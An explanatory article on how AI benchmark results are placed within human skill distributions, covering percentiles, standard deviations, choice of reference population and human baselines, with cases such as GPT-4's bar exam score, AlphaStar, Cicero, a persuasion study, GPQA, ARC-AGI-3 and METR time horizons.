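# Comparing AI Systems with the Distribution of Human Skill

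## Percentiles, standard deviations and the +2SD human

Comparing an AI system with the distribution of human skill means finding where the system's result falls among those of people who attempt the same task. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, describes human skill on most tasks as ranging from people who cannot do them at all to world champions. Discussions of AI often leave out this range by using the single phrase "human-level". In chess, Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results, run from about 800 for a beginner to about 2800 for the world champion. A program rated 1800 would beat most people who have ever learned the game but lose to the champion almost every time.

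Most comparisons of this kind measure an AI system against one of three people: the average person, the +2SD human (a person two standard deviations above the average of a stated population), or the best player (the highest-performing person known on the task, living or dead). "Player" here also covers people who do tasks that aren't games, such as reading X-rays. The same result can put a system above one of these people and well below another.

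### One score among a thousand players

In a hypothetical game, 1,000 players take the same long test of playing strength. The average score is 500. About 680 players score between 400 and 600, only 23 score above 700, and the best player scores 830. An AI system takes the test and scores 690.

The system scores 690, which is 190 points above the median player and higher than 971 of the 1,000 players. It is also 10 points below the +2SD human in this group, who scores 700, and 140 points below the best player, with 28 other people in between. This result could support either the headline "AI reaches human level" or the headline "AI still no match for humans".

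Some writers would rather give up the phrase "human level". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* objects that people differ so much at any given kind of mental work that no such level exists. The LessWrong discussion *Taboo human-level intelligence* objects that the term suggests a single dimension of ability, with a threshold where something drastic happens. AI Impacts (2014) kept the phrase but listed what its users have to settle first, including which human skills the system must reproduce and whether it still counts if it costs ten billion dollars a year to run. Cost doesn't affect a system's position among humans, though, so in the example 690 would fall in the same place among the 1,000 players whatever the system cost to run.

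### From scores to positions

A distribution shows how many people in a group got each score. The median is the score with half the group above it and half below. In the example the median and the average are both 500, but they can differ. If one player scored a million, the average would rise by about 1,000 points and the median would stay the same.

A percentile is the percentage of the reference population that a person or system outperforms, where the reference population is the group of people they are compared with. An AI system that outscores 971 players in 1,000 is at about the 97th percentile. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, which covers the American university admissions test, instead counts everyone with an equal or lower score. The difference hardly matters on a long test, but on a ten-question quiz where 30% of people get full marks, a perfect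 score is at the 70th percentile under the first definition and the 100th under the College Board's.

Percentiles use only the order of the scores. The standard deviation (SD) also uses their sizes, and measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Calculating it means squaring each player's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives distant scores extra weight, so a player 200 points from the average contributes sixteen times as much as a player 50 points away. In the example the SD is 100 points.

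With an average and an SD in hand, any score converts to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average:

z = (score − average) / SD

The AI system's z-score is (690 − 500) / 100 = +1.9, and the best player's is +3.3. A z-score has no units, so a position in this game can be compared with one in chess or sprinting.

Converting a z-score to a percentile requires the shape of the distribution. The usual assumption is a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell-shaped curve in which about 68% of people lie within one SD of the average and about 95% within two. *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a table from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists the share of people between the average and each z-score. For z = 2 that share is 0.47725. Adding the half of the population below the average gives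 0.97725, or the 97.7th percentile.

| z-score | Percentile | One person in N scores higher | Expected number above, out of 1,000 | Same position on an IQ scale (average 100, SD 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 | 500 | 100 |
| +1 | 84.1 | 6 | 159 | 115 |
| +2 | 97.7 | 44 | 23 | 130 |
| +3 | 99.87 | 741 | 1.3 | 145 |
| +4 | 99.997 | about 31,600 | 0.03 | 160 |

The +2SD human is therefore about one person in 44, good enough to stand out in most groups but far from famous. On an IQ scale, +2SD is a score of 130.

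A player who improves from the average to +1 SD overtakes 341 of the 1,000 players. Improving from +1 to +2 SD takes the player past another 136, and from +2 to +3 SD past only 21 more. Percentiles therefore make large differences in score look trivial near the top of the range. The AI system scores 140 points below the best player, a gap almost three quarters as large as the system's lead over the median player, yet the two are less than three percentile points apart. Someone who hears "97th percentile" will probably think the system is nearly as good as the best player.

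### The population behind the number

"Two standard deviations above average" is meaningful only if the population is specified. Suppose the 1,000 players live in a town of 10,000, and the other 9,000 residents, who have never played, take the test too. They average 200, again with an SD of 100. The average for the whole town is 230, and its SD is about 135, because the gap between players and non-players adds to the spread. A townsperson two SDs above average therefore scores 499, about the same as an ordinary player.

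The AI system has not changed, but its 690 points now give it a z-score of +3.4, far above the town's +2SD human, and it outscores 9,971 of the 10,000 residents. Among players, it is just short of the +2SD human. Among only the fifty strongest players, it would rank thirtieth, below their median.

The town also shows that the two readings of "+2SD" can give different scores when the distribution is not normal. Its scores form a big hump of non-players with a smaller hump of players to the right. About 5% of residents score above 499, which is two standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3% under a normal curve. The 97.7th percentile is roughly 575. A claim about the +2SD human in such a population is therefore ambiguous unless "+2SD" is defined as a z-score or a percentile. The same problem arises with real distributions, many of which have more people far from the average than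 the normal curve predicts.

The same effect appears in a milder form in published SAT results. The College Board gives two percentiles for every score, one among all American students in the last two years of high school, whether or not they usually take the test, and another among recent graduates who took it. The medians are close, at about 1010 and 1020 respectively, but test-takers' scores are more spread out in both directions. A total of 1420 is at the 98th percentile of all students but only the 94th of test-takers, whose 98th percentile is 1510. The +2SD marks are therefore about 90 points apart. Near the bottom the order reverses, and a score of 900 ranks slightly higher among test-takers than among all students.

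For AI, the obvious neutral population is everybody, but hardly any test has a sample of everybody. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero and Martínez-Plumed, 2026) argues that "human level" often misleads because the human scores come from a narrow group. It proposes scales on which each level corresponds to a probability of success across the whole world population, with a constant factor between levels. If the factor were ten, a tenth as many people could do the task at each level up. The human data come from sources such as PISA and TIMSS, two international school assessments. The method uses language models to extrapolate between demographic groups, from those samples to the world population, on the hypothesis that the models have absorbed a great deal of information about human populations. The results for most of humanity are therefore estimates that depend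 heavily on that hypothesis.

### Skill and score

A score on one test on one occasion is only indirect evidence of skill, the lasting ability that makes good scores likely. Suppose the 1,000 players take the test again and a typical player's score moves up or down by 20 points. Luck on the retest could then erase the AI system's ten-point deficit against the +2SD human, but not its 140-point deficit against the best player.

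A test can hide differences in skill. AI Impacts cites a round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one person scored 100. The entrants who scored zero almost certainly differed in ability, but the problems were too hard to separate them. A test that is too easy hides differences among the strongest players. If a hundred of the 1,000 players got every question right, the best player and the hundredth-best would be tied, and an AI system with a perfect score could be as skilled as any of them or better than all of them.

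*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) also objects to benchmark totals, because they have been poor at predicting whether a system will succeed on a particular question. It instead rates how much each question demands of several general capabilities, and gives each system an ability level on the same scales. These levels do not depend on who else took the test, which helps in predicting what a system can do. However, they do not show where the system stands among people until someone measures people on the same scales.

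### Why the champion got the attention

For most of the history of game-playing programs, the public compared them with the best player rather than with the average player or the +2SD human. IBM's team built the chess computer described in *Deep Blue* to beat the strongest human in the world, and in May 1997 it defeated the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Carnegie Mellon University's Fredkin Prize paid $5,000 for the first machine to reach master level, $10,000 for the first to reach international master level and $100,000 for the first to beat a world champion. Even the master-level prize required play far above that of an ordinary club player, and no prize marked the point where a program passed the average player. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reported that the worldwide debate about the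 machine surprised the winners.

Go followed the same pattern in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Google had picked Lee as the best player of the past decade, and it counted tens of millions of live-stream viewers in China. The match displaced reports of North Korean threats from the headlines, according to The Jakarta Post's *Go-playing program AlphaGo defeats human champion 4-1* (2016).

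Comparing an AI system with a champion is convenient because nobody has to survey a thousand people and the result is a win or a loss. The choice of population also stops mattering. In the example, the best player has 830 points whether the group is the fifty strongest players, all 1,000 or the whole town. Picking the champion can still take some judgment. Lee had 18 world titles, but Ke Jie was the top-ranked player in 2016. AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 the following year.

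A match against a champion provides no data on other players, so it can't yield an average, an SD or a count of the people between the machine and the middle of the distribution. A loss is especially easy to misread. Deep Blue lost 4–2 to Kasparov in February 1996 and beat him fifteen months later, so anyone who followed only those matches would have learned that the computer was worse than the human and then that it was better. Its standing against the rest of the chess world can hardly have changed. A player who takes two points out of six from Kasparov already outplays nearly everyone who knows the rules, and Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had beaten a grandmaster in the 1980s. The 1997 match was level before the sixth and last game. If Kasparov had won that game, the headlines would have been the opposite, but the same few people in the world would have been able to give Deep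 Blue a contest.

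## Choosing the group of people to compare with

Comparing an AI system with people other than the champion requires a reference population. Researchers have mostly used all adults, the people who do the activity, qualified professionals, or the people who sat a particular exam. Exam-takers are the cheapest group to use, because exam boards have already tested thousands of them and often publish the scores. Game sites likewise keep ratings of their regular players. To test professionals or a representative sample of all adults, researchers usually have to recruit and pay people themselves.

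OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave percentiles for the language model GPT-4 on more than twenty exams and contests, nearly all taken by different groups of people. It scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, and below the 5th on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 looks much worse at programming than at law on these figures partly because Codeforces compared it with people who program competitively. Most adults can't program at all. GPT-4 solved 67% of a set of Python exercises on which the average adult would probably score zero, so its programming percentile among all adults would have been far above the 5th.

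Even a single exam can have several groups behind it, like the two that the College Board uses for the SAT.

### A game that one adult in twenty plays

Suppose 50,000 of a country's million adults play a certain game, and every player is better than every non-player, which is nearly true for a game that takes months to learn. Here, "+2SD" means the 97.7th percentile.

The adult at +2SD has 22,750 adults above them, all of whom are players, so 45.5% of players are better than this person. Someone who ranks very high among adults is therefore slightly better than the average player, with a z-score among players of about +0.1.

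Only 1,138 adults, all of them players, rank above the +2SD player. This puts the +2SD player at the 99.89th percentile of adults, or one adult in 879, which on a normal curve would be a z-score of about +3.05. An AI system that had just reached the level of the +2SD adult would still have to overtake about 21,600 people to reach the level of the +2SD player.

The size of the gap depends on how many people play.

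| Share of adults who play | Percentile of the +2SD adult among players | Percentile of the +2SD player among adults | One adult in N is better than the +2SD player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.7 | 97.7 | 44 |
| 50% | 95.4 | 98.9 | 88 |
| 20% | 88.6 | 99.5 | 220 |
| 5% | 54.5 | 99.89 | 879 |
| 1% | below every player | 99.98 | about 4,400 |

If fewer than 2.3% of adults play, the +2SD adult has never played the game.

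In real life, some non-players would beat the weakest players, perhaps because they used to play or are good at similar games. If a fifth of the 22,750 people above the +2SD adult were non-players, that adult would rank at about the 64th percentile of players instead of the 55th, which is still far below the 97.7th.

### Skill now and skill after training

Because most people have no training in most learned skills, "+2SD human" can mean two things. It can mean a person whose actual skill is at the 97.7th percentile of adults, who in the example is a middling player. It can also mean a person with +2SD talent who has trained as much as the players have. If players are no more talented than other adults, this second person would be at about the 97.7th percentile of players. The same phrase can therefore refer to a skill level reached by one adult in 44 or by one in 879.

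Players are probably more talented at their game than other adults, because people with a knack for a game are more likely to take it up and keep playing. Suppose the average player is one SD above the average adult in talent, with the same spread. An adult two SDs above the average adult in talent would then be only one SD above the average player after equal training, at the 84th percentile of players.

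Researchers can directly measure the +2SD human among adults as they are now by testing enough of them. To find the +2SD human among adults who had all been trained, they would have to pick adults at random, train them for years and then test them. In practice, anyone who uses the term in this second sense is guessing what untrained people could achieve with training. But the first sense is useless for specialised work. Far fewer than 2.3% of adults are surgeons, so the +2SD adult at surgery has never performed an operation, and an AI system could surpass this person while being unfit to operate in any hospital.

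The two meanings come closer together for skills that nearly everyone practises, such as reading or holding a conversation.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over a reference population began in March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, "around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 10th percentile. Half of the exam's marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written answers.

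Martínez (2024) found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that OpenAI had cited no source for GPT-4's 90th percentile figure. The researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned the figure in a footnote to a draft paper, referring to a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, so people who wanted one used charts from Illinois, which had a similar exam of its own until 2019.

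On a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile, but most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. In February 2023, 62% of first-time candidates passed, compared with 35% of repeaters. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

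Martínez then placed GPT-4's score among three other groups. For July candidates there was another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates he had to estimate the distribution, which he assumed was normal. He took the average from official figures and worked out the SD from New York's pass mark and pass rate, using the z-score formula in reverse:

SD = (pass mark − average) / z-score of the pass mark

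The comparison with people who passed the bar exam excludes everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-time takers score below 270 and about 62% score below GPT-4, so about 31% pass with a lower score than GPT-4's. Since about 69% pass, GPT-4 outscored about 45% of those who passed (31/69).

| People compared with GPT-4 | Whole exam (percentile) | Multiple choice | Written papers |
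|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois, mostly repeating | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45 | 69 | 15 |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48 for the last group, which is his figure for a score of 300.)

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, law professors who had worked on the simulated exam, defended the 90th-percentile estimate, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the repeat test-takers in the February group. Both sides agreed that the lack of published score distributions made it difficult to convert scores to percentiles.

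The score itself was more reliable than the percentile, at least in part. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice questions in 50 trials, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original work. He had more doubt about the scores on the written papers, because GPT-4's graders had departed from the official procedure.

GPT-4's score of 298 could fall anywhere from the 45th to the 90th percentile, depending on which candidates it was compared with. The term "test takers" was too vague, and most readers surely took it to mean the aspiring lawyers who sit the exam in a normal year. The February chart described a group that few of those readers would have chosen. GPT-4 was still a large advance over GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at the 2nd percentile of first-time test takers.

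Nobody in the dispute compared GPT-4 with all adults, but its percentile can be roughly estimated. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers among some 260 million adults. If every lawyer could still score as well as on the day of the exam, and nobody else could, about 0.3% of adults would outscore GPT-4. The same performance that put it below the middle of those who passed would then put it at the 99.7th percentile of all adults.

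The choice of comparison group matters less for higher scores. In Martínez's figures, a score of 280 is at the 73rd percentile of February candidates but the 15th percentile of those who passed, while a score of 370 is at the 99th percentile or higher in every group. Newer models have scored higher. GPT-4 missed about 49 of the 200 multiple-choice questions. Descrybe, which sells a rival legal AI system, tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (2026), and each missed between 13 and 23.

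The February and July bar exams still attract different groups of people. In March, NCBE (2026) reported an average multiple-choice score of 131.2 for the 18,063 people who sat the February exam. In September, NCBE reported an average of 140.7 for the 44,472 who sat the July exam. Anyone who converts a new model's score into a percentile still has to choose which group to compare it with, as in 2023.

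### Ranked players in StarCraft and Diplomacy

Online games keep a record of everyone who plays, so the reference population should be easier to state. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players build and command armies in real time. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that it ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. These were the about 90,000 people on the game's European server who had played enough in recent months to be placed in a league, so roughly 180 players ranked above AlphaStar. Its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment, as most players had, and didn't know which account belonged to the program.

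DeepMind (2019) announced the result as "above 99.8% of active players on Battle.net", the game's online service, and did not mention that the comparison was restricted to Europe. Players in the Americas and Asia have their own servers, and AlphaStar's percentile among them could have been higher or lower.

Even if StarCraft II had a hundred casual or former players for every ranked one, less than 2% of Europe's 600 million or so adults would have played it, and the +2SD adult would not be among them. An early version of AlphaStar, which had only learned to imitate human games, was better than 84% of ranked players. A comparison with all adults could hardly have distinguished that version from the final one.

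Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of the players was a program. It finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This condition excludes people who played only once, because a single result is poor evidence of skill. Among the 19 participants who had played at least five games, Cicero came second. Narrowing the group therefore made little difference to its position, unlike on the bar exam. But the group was small and consisted of people who liked a fast version of the game, with five minutes for each round of negotiation.

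The seven players' scores in each of Cicero's games add up to 100%, so every point Cicero won lowered the average of the people it was compared with. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a later study of the program, repeats the summary that Cicero scored over twice the human average. An equal share would be 14.3%, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

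The later study also points out that the original work left it unclear whether Cicero succeeded through its conversation or its strategy. The league didn't score negotiation separately, so Cicero's place in the top 10% reflects how well it won Diplomacy games and can't be read as a ranking of its negotiating skill.

### Ordinary people and experts in one experiment

Nearly everyone sometimes tries to persuade other people, and some people do it for a living, so AI persuaders can be compared with both groups. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants then exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared each persuader's effect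 with that of a neutral chat about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Representative of the UK, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Worked for a fundraising firm, saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
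| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better in major international competitions, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 coached elite debaters | Some of the same debaters after about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems beat every group, but by very different margins. They moved opinions by about 13 points, nearly three times as much as a random layperson and about one and a half times as much as an elite debater. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and the highest was 9.9 points, so the AI systems outperformed even the best person in the sample on this task.

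The choice of group mattered more when the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' writing speed and message length. The AI then tied with the coached debaters, with an effect of just under 10 points. That is still about twice the effect of the random laypeople, though the comparison is rougher because the two groups took part in different studies. Under these limits, someone who compared the AI only with laypeople would have reported a large AI advantage, even though it did no better than the coached debaters.

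The study also provides some evidence about talent and training. The selected laypeople, who had no professional training, were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random ones, which is more than two thirds of the gap between the random laypeople and the elite debaters. Talent may not explain all of this difference, because the selected group also had about three hours of practice in the tournament and could win prizes of up to £1,000, while the random group could win £10. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more factual claims, but it raised their persuasiveness by only about one point, which was too small a gain to rule out chance.

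The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the selected laypeople. Much of that experience was probably with spoken conversation, whereas the experiment used text. Professionals represent highly skilled people well only if the task resembles their work.

### A broad sample or practitioners

One argument for using a broad sample of adults is that it changes little from year to year, whereas the people who take the bar exam differ between February and July, and ranked StarCraft players leave the population if they take a few months off. A broad sample also allows comparisons between tasks. If GPT-4's results in law and programming had both been percentiles of all adults, readers could have compared them.

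Researchers sometimes choose a comparison group because it is easy to recruit. Romero and Martínez-Plumed complain that the "humans" in AI research are often graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers, and they would use the whole world population instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

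A broad sample contains few people who can do specialised work. A thousand randomly chosen adults would include about 50 players of the game in the example, and only one of them would be as good as the +2SD player. A thousand randomly chosen American adults would include about five lawyers. A barely competent AI lawyer and an excellent one would both rank above 99% of such a sample, so nobody could tell them apart by their percentiles.

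Employers need a comparison with practitioners, whose work the system would take over. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that campaigns could use AI to replace their professional persuaders in text conversations, since it did better than both experts and laypeople. A lead over random laypeople would not have supported that conclusion. The researchers also tested the canvassers on something close to their usual job, raising money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. Each participant could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

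Burnell and colleagues intend their broad sample for measuring general mental abilities, and they accept that it isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a system for a particular job. They write that anyone planning to do so has to test the system on that job.

Practitioners are harder to define than adults. A lawyer might be anyone with a licence, anyone who practises, or anyone who practises in the relevant field, and each narrower definition can change the system's percentile. Excluding people who failed the bar exam lowered GPT-4 from the 62nd percentile to the 45th. A writer can therefore make the figure more impressive by widening the group or more modest by narrowing it. Even a carefully chosen group leaves people out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better than the persuaders they tested.

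Many users of an AI system would otherwise do the task themselves. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer would read the lease alone, so the useful comparison is with adults who have no legal training. GPT-4's written answers on the bar exam ranked at the 15th percentile of people who had passed. A law firm in 2023 had little use for a writer at that level, but few tenants could have written answers as good.

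## Measuring how well people do on the same task

After choosing a reference population, researchers have to test a sample of its members on the task they gave the AI system. Those people's scores form a human baseline, which many tests of AI systems lack. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about pictures. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people took the test. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave their screen resolution. Nobody could repeat the original studies from the published descriptions, though Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the studies may have been careful.

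### From recruitment to scoring

Collecting a baseline is much like running a psychology experiment. Kang and colleagues hired 100 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service, and tested another 20 in person. The online participants adjusted a box on the screen to match a credit card held up to it, so that the pictures would be the same physical size on every monitor. Eight attention checks were scattered through the session, and nobody in the final sample failed more than two.

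People who are paid the same regardless of their score have little reason to double-check their answers. Bored participants score lower, which makes the AI system look better by comparison.

People and AI systems should get the same instructions. Burnell and colleagues would give both the same wording, answer format, external tools and worked examples, if there are any. They would also keep the test questions private, because a model trained on the answers has an advantage over people seeing the questions for the first time. Earlier exposure can also give some people an advantage. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, counts only a person's first run at a game. It decided not to base its official scoring on people who had played on its website, because some might have played anonymously before logging in.

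Kang and colleagues measured how much people's scores depend on the test conditions. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after the picture. Those who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, while those who read the question first and had unlimited time got 81.0% right. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first group but only 6 beat the second. The researchers recommend the second group's conditions as the standard because they are closest to how models take the test.

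The answer format made a similar difference. Most of the experiment offered two answers per question. When another 33 participants answered some of the questions with the original two to five options, accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower.

One of the tests, V*, covers small details in large pictures. Its published human score is 98.95%, but participants in the new experiment scored at most 60.6%, even with only two answers to choose from. They saw the pictures at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, which probably explains much of the gap. On one V* question, 13 of 14 chatbot-type models answered correctly, while at most two in five people did under any condition. People may have missed it because of their eyesight or the screen size, so a comparison of reasoning ability should not count that question.

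*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish details that help readers spot such problems. Developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how the human test differed from the AI system's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical.

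### How good is the best of ten?

Some studies report that an AI system beat every person who took part. How much this means depends on the number of people.

Suppose a study tests ten people chosen at random from a population, and then an eleventh person from the same population takes the test. Leaving ties aside, each of the eleven is equally likely to have the highest score, so the newcomer has a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of the original ten. The best of ten people therefore outperforms 10/11 of the population on average, which is about the 91st percentile. For a sample of n people, the average position of the best is:

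n / (n + 1)

The best person in a particular study can rank well above or below this. The chance that all n people fall below a given percentile is that percentile, as a fraction, raised to the power n. For ten people and the 74th percentile, this is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. About one in twenty studies of this size will have a "best human" whom at least a quarter of the population could beat.

The same rule gives the number of people needed to include someone above +2SD, here meaning the 97.7th percentile. The chance that a random person is not above it is 0.97725. For a 95% chance that at least one person is, n has to satisfy:

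0.97725ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 131.

| People tested | Average percentile of the best | Range in nine studies out of ten | Chance that at least one is above +2SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 55 to 99 | 11% |
| 10 | 91 | 74 to 99.5 | 21% |
| 30 | 97 | 90 to 99.8 | 50% |
| 100 | 99.0 | 97 to 99.95 | 90% |
| 131 | 99.2 | 97.7 to 99.96 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 99.7 to 99.995 | almost 100% |

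An AI system that beats the best of ten random adults has probably beaten someone around the 91st percentile of adults. The system may be far better than that, but a comparison with ten people can't show it, and four out of five such samples include no one more than two standard deviations above the mean. The best performer in a country of millions will usually be far better than the best of ten.

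The highest scorer was also probably a bit lucky on the day, particularly if everyone took the test only once.

Researchers may prefer to compare AI systems with a high percentile of human scores rather than the top score. The most demanding profile that Burnell and colleagues describe places an AI system at the 99th percentile of their human sample in all ten of the mental abilities they list. They considered requiring it to match the sample's top scorer, which would be somewhat stricter, but objected that the uncertainty around a maximum score is hard to quantify.

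In a sample of 1,000 people with normally distributed scores, the 99th percentile will usually lie between 2.2 and 2.6 SD above the population mean, and the top score between 2.7 and 3.9 SD above it. The range for the top score also depends on the normal curve holding for the most extreme person in a thousand. The top score tends to rise as the sample grows, so an AI system will usually need a higher score to match the best of 1,000 people than the best of 100. The 99th percentile stays about the same, but in a sample of 100 it depends on the top one or two scores and is hardly more reliable than the maximum.

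### Two scores for experts on the same questions

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They reported that experts answered 81.2% of the questions correctly. In 2024 OpenAI hired people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and these people scored 69.7%.

Most of the difference probably comes from how Rein and colleagues chose the questions. They started with a larger set, on which experts scored about 65%. For the Diamond set, they kept questions that both experts who checked them answered correctly, along with some that one expert got wrong before recognising the mistake. The 81.2% comes from those same experts' answers.

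Suppose 1,000 questions are equally hard, and every expert has a 65% chance of getting each one right. Two experts will both be right on about 420 of them. If researchers keep only those 420, the two experts score 100% on them, but a third expert will still score about 65%.

The selection lowered non-experts' scores, because most of them also had to get a question wrong for it to enter the Diamond set. Their recorded score is 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

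OpenAI's experts had not seen the questions before, so their score doesn't have this flaw, though OpenAI published little about who they were or how they worked. OpenAI's o1 model scored 77.3% in a single attempt, above the PhDs OpenAI had hired but below the experts in the original paper. Newer models have passed both groups' scores.

### The typical finisher in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game in person, and a game qualified only if it was easy enough for people.

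The score depends on how many actions a player needs. *VISTA* (2026) sets out the official formula for a level that the AI system completes:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human reference. A system that takes twice as many actions as the reference scores 25% on that level, and one that takes at least 7% fewer gets the maximum of 115%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, with level 5 weighing five times as much as level 1, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game of five levels, a system that finishes only the first three can get at most 6/15, or 40%.

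The human reference for ARC-AGI-3 has changed since the test came out in March 2026. The Decoder reported that it was originally the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize explained in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that this standard was so strict that one unlucky early choice could largely determine a player's score. Even the best player overall could score below 100%, because one weak level lowered the total and strong levels, then capped at 100%, couldn't make up for it.

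The reference is now the "upper-median" player among those who completed the level, which means whoever came third if four or five people completed it, or sixth if all ten did.

On average, the second-best of ten people is at about the 82nd percentile and the sixth-best at about the 45th, so the sixth-best is much easier to match. If only four or five of the ten finished, the third-best is at about the 73rd percentile of everyone who tried. A score of 100% therefore means roughly that the system was as efficient as a typical person who finished. That person is further above the average player on levels where many people failed.

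AI systems reached this standard quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on the games ARC Prize doesn't publish rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes a model its observations and stores its notes. With a harness that also preserved its reasoning between requests, the model scored 99.9% and took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

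This puts GPT-6 Astra above the typical finisher. It can't show whether the model is above the +2SD player, because the cap hides large leads and ten players per game are too few to identify one. ARC Prize also counts only actions in the game, not reasoning steps or calls to other software, so a model can think for any length of time between moves.

### Professionals on the clock

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays people who work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks that it also gives to AI models. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the people take. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Any error in the human times therefore carries over into the model's time horizon.

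Long tasks are expensive to test on people. In January, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them, so it had to rely on estimates for the others.

METR's analysis also averages only the successful human attempts. Suppose five professionals try a task, and two finish in four hours while three give up after eight. The recorded time is four hours, though most of them would have needed more than eight. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's method thus understated how well the models compare with the professionals as a group. For the same reason, a reference taken only from people who finished an ARC-AGI-3 level is stricter than it looks.

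The differences between individual professionals are even larger. If the people METR tested were faster or slower than usual by the typical spread, the time horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of ten hours could then really be four hours or 23. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't alter the trend.

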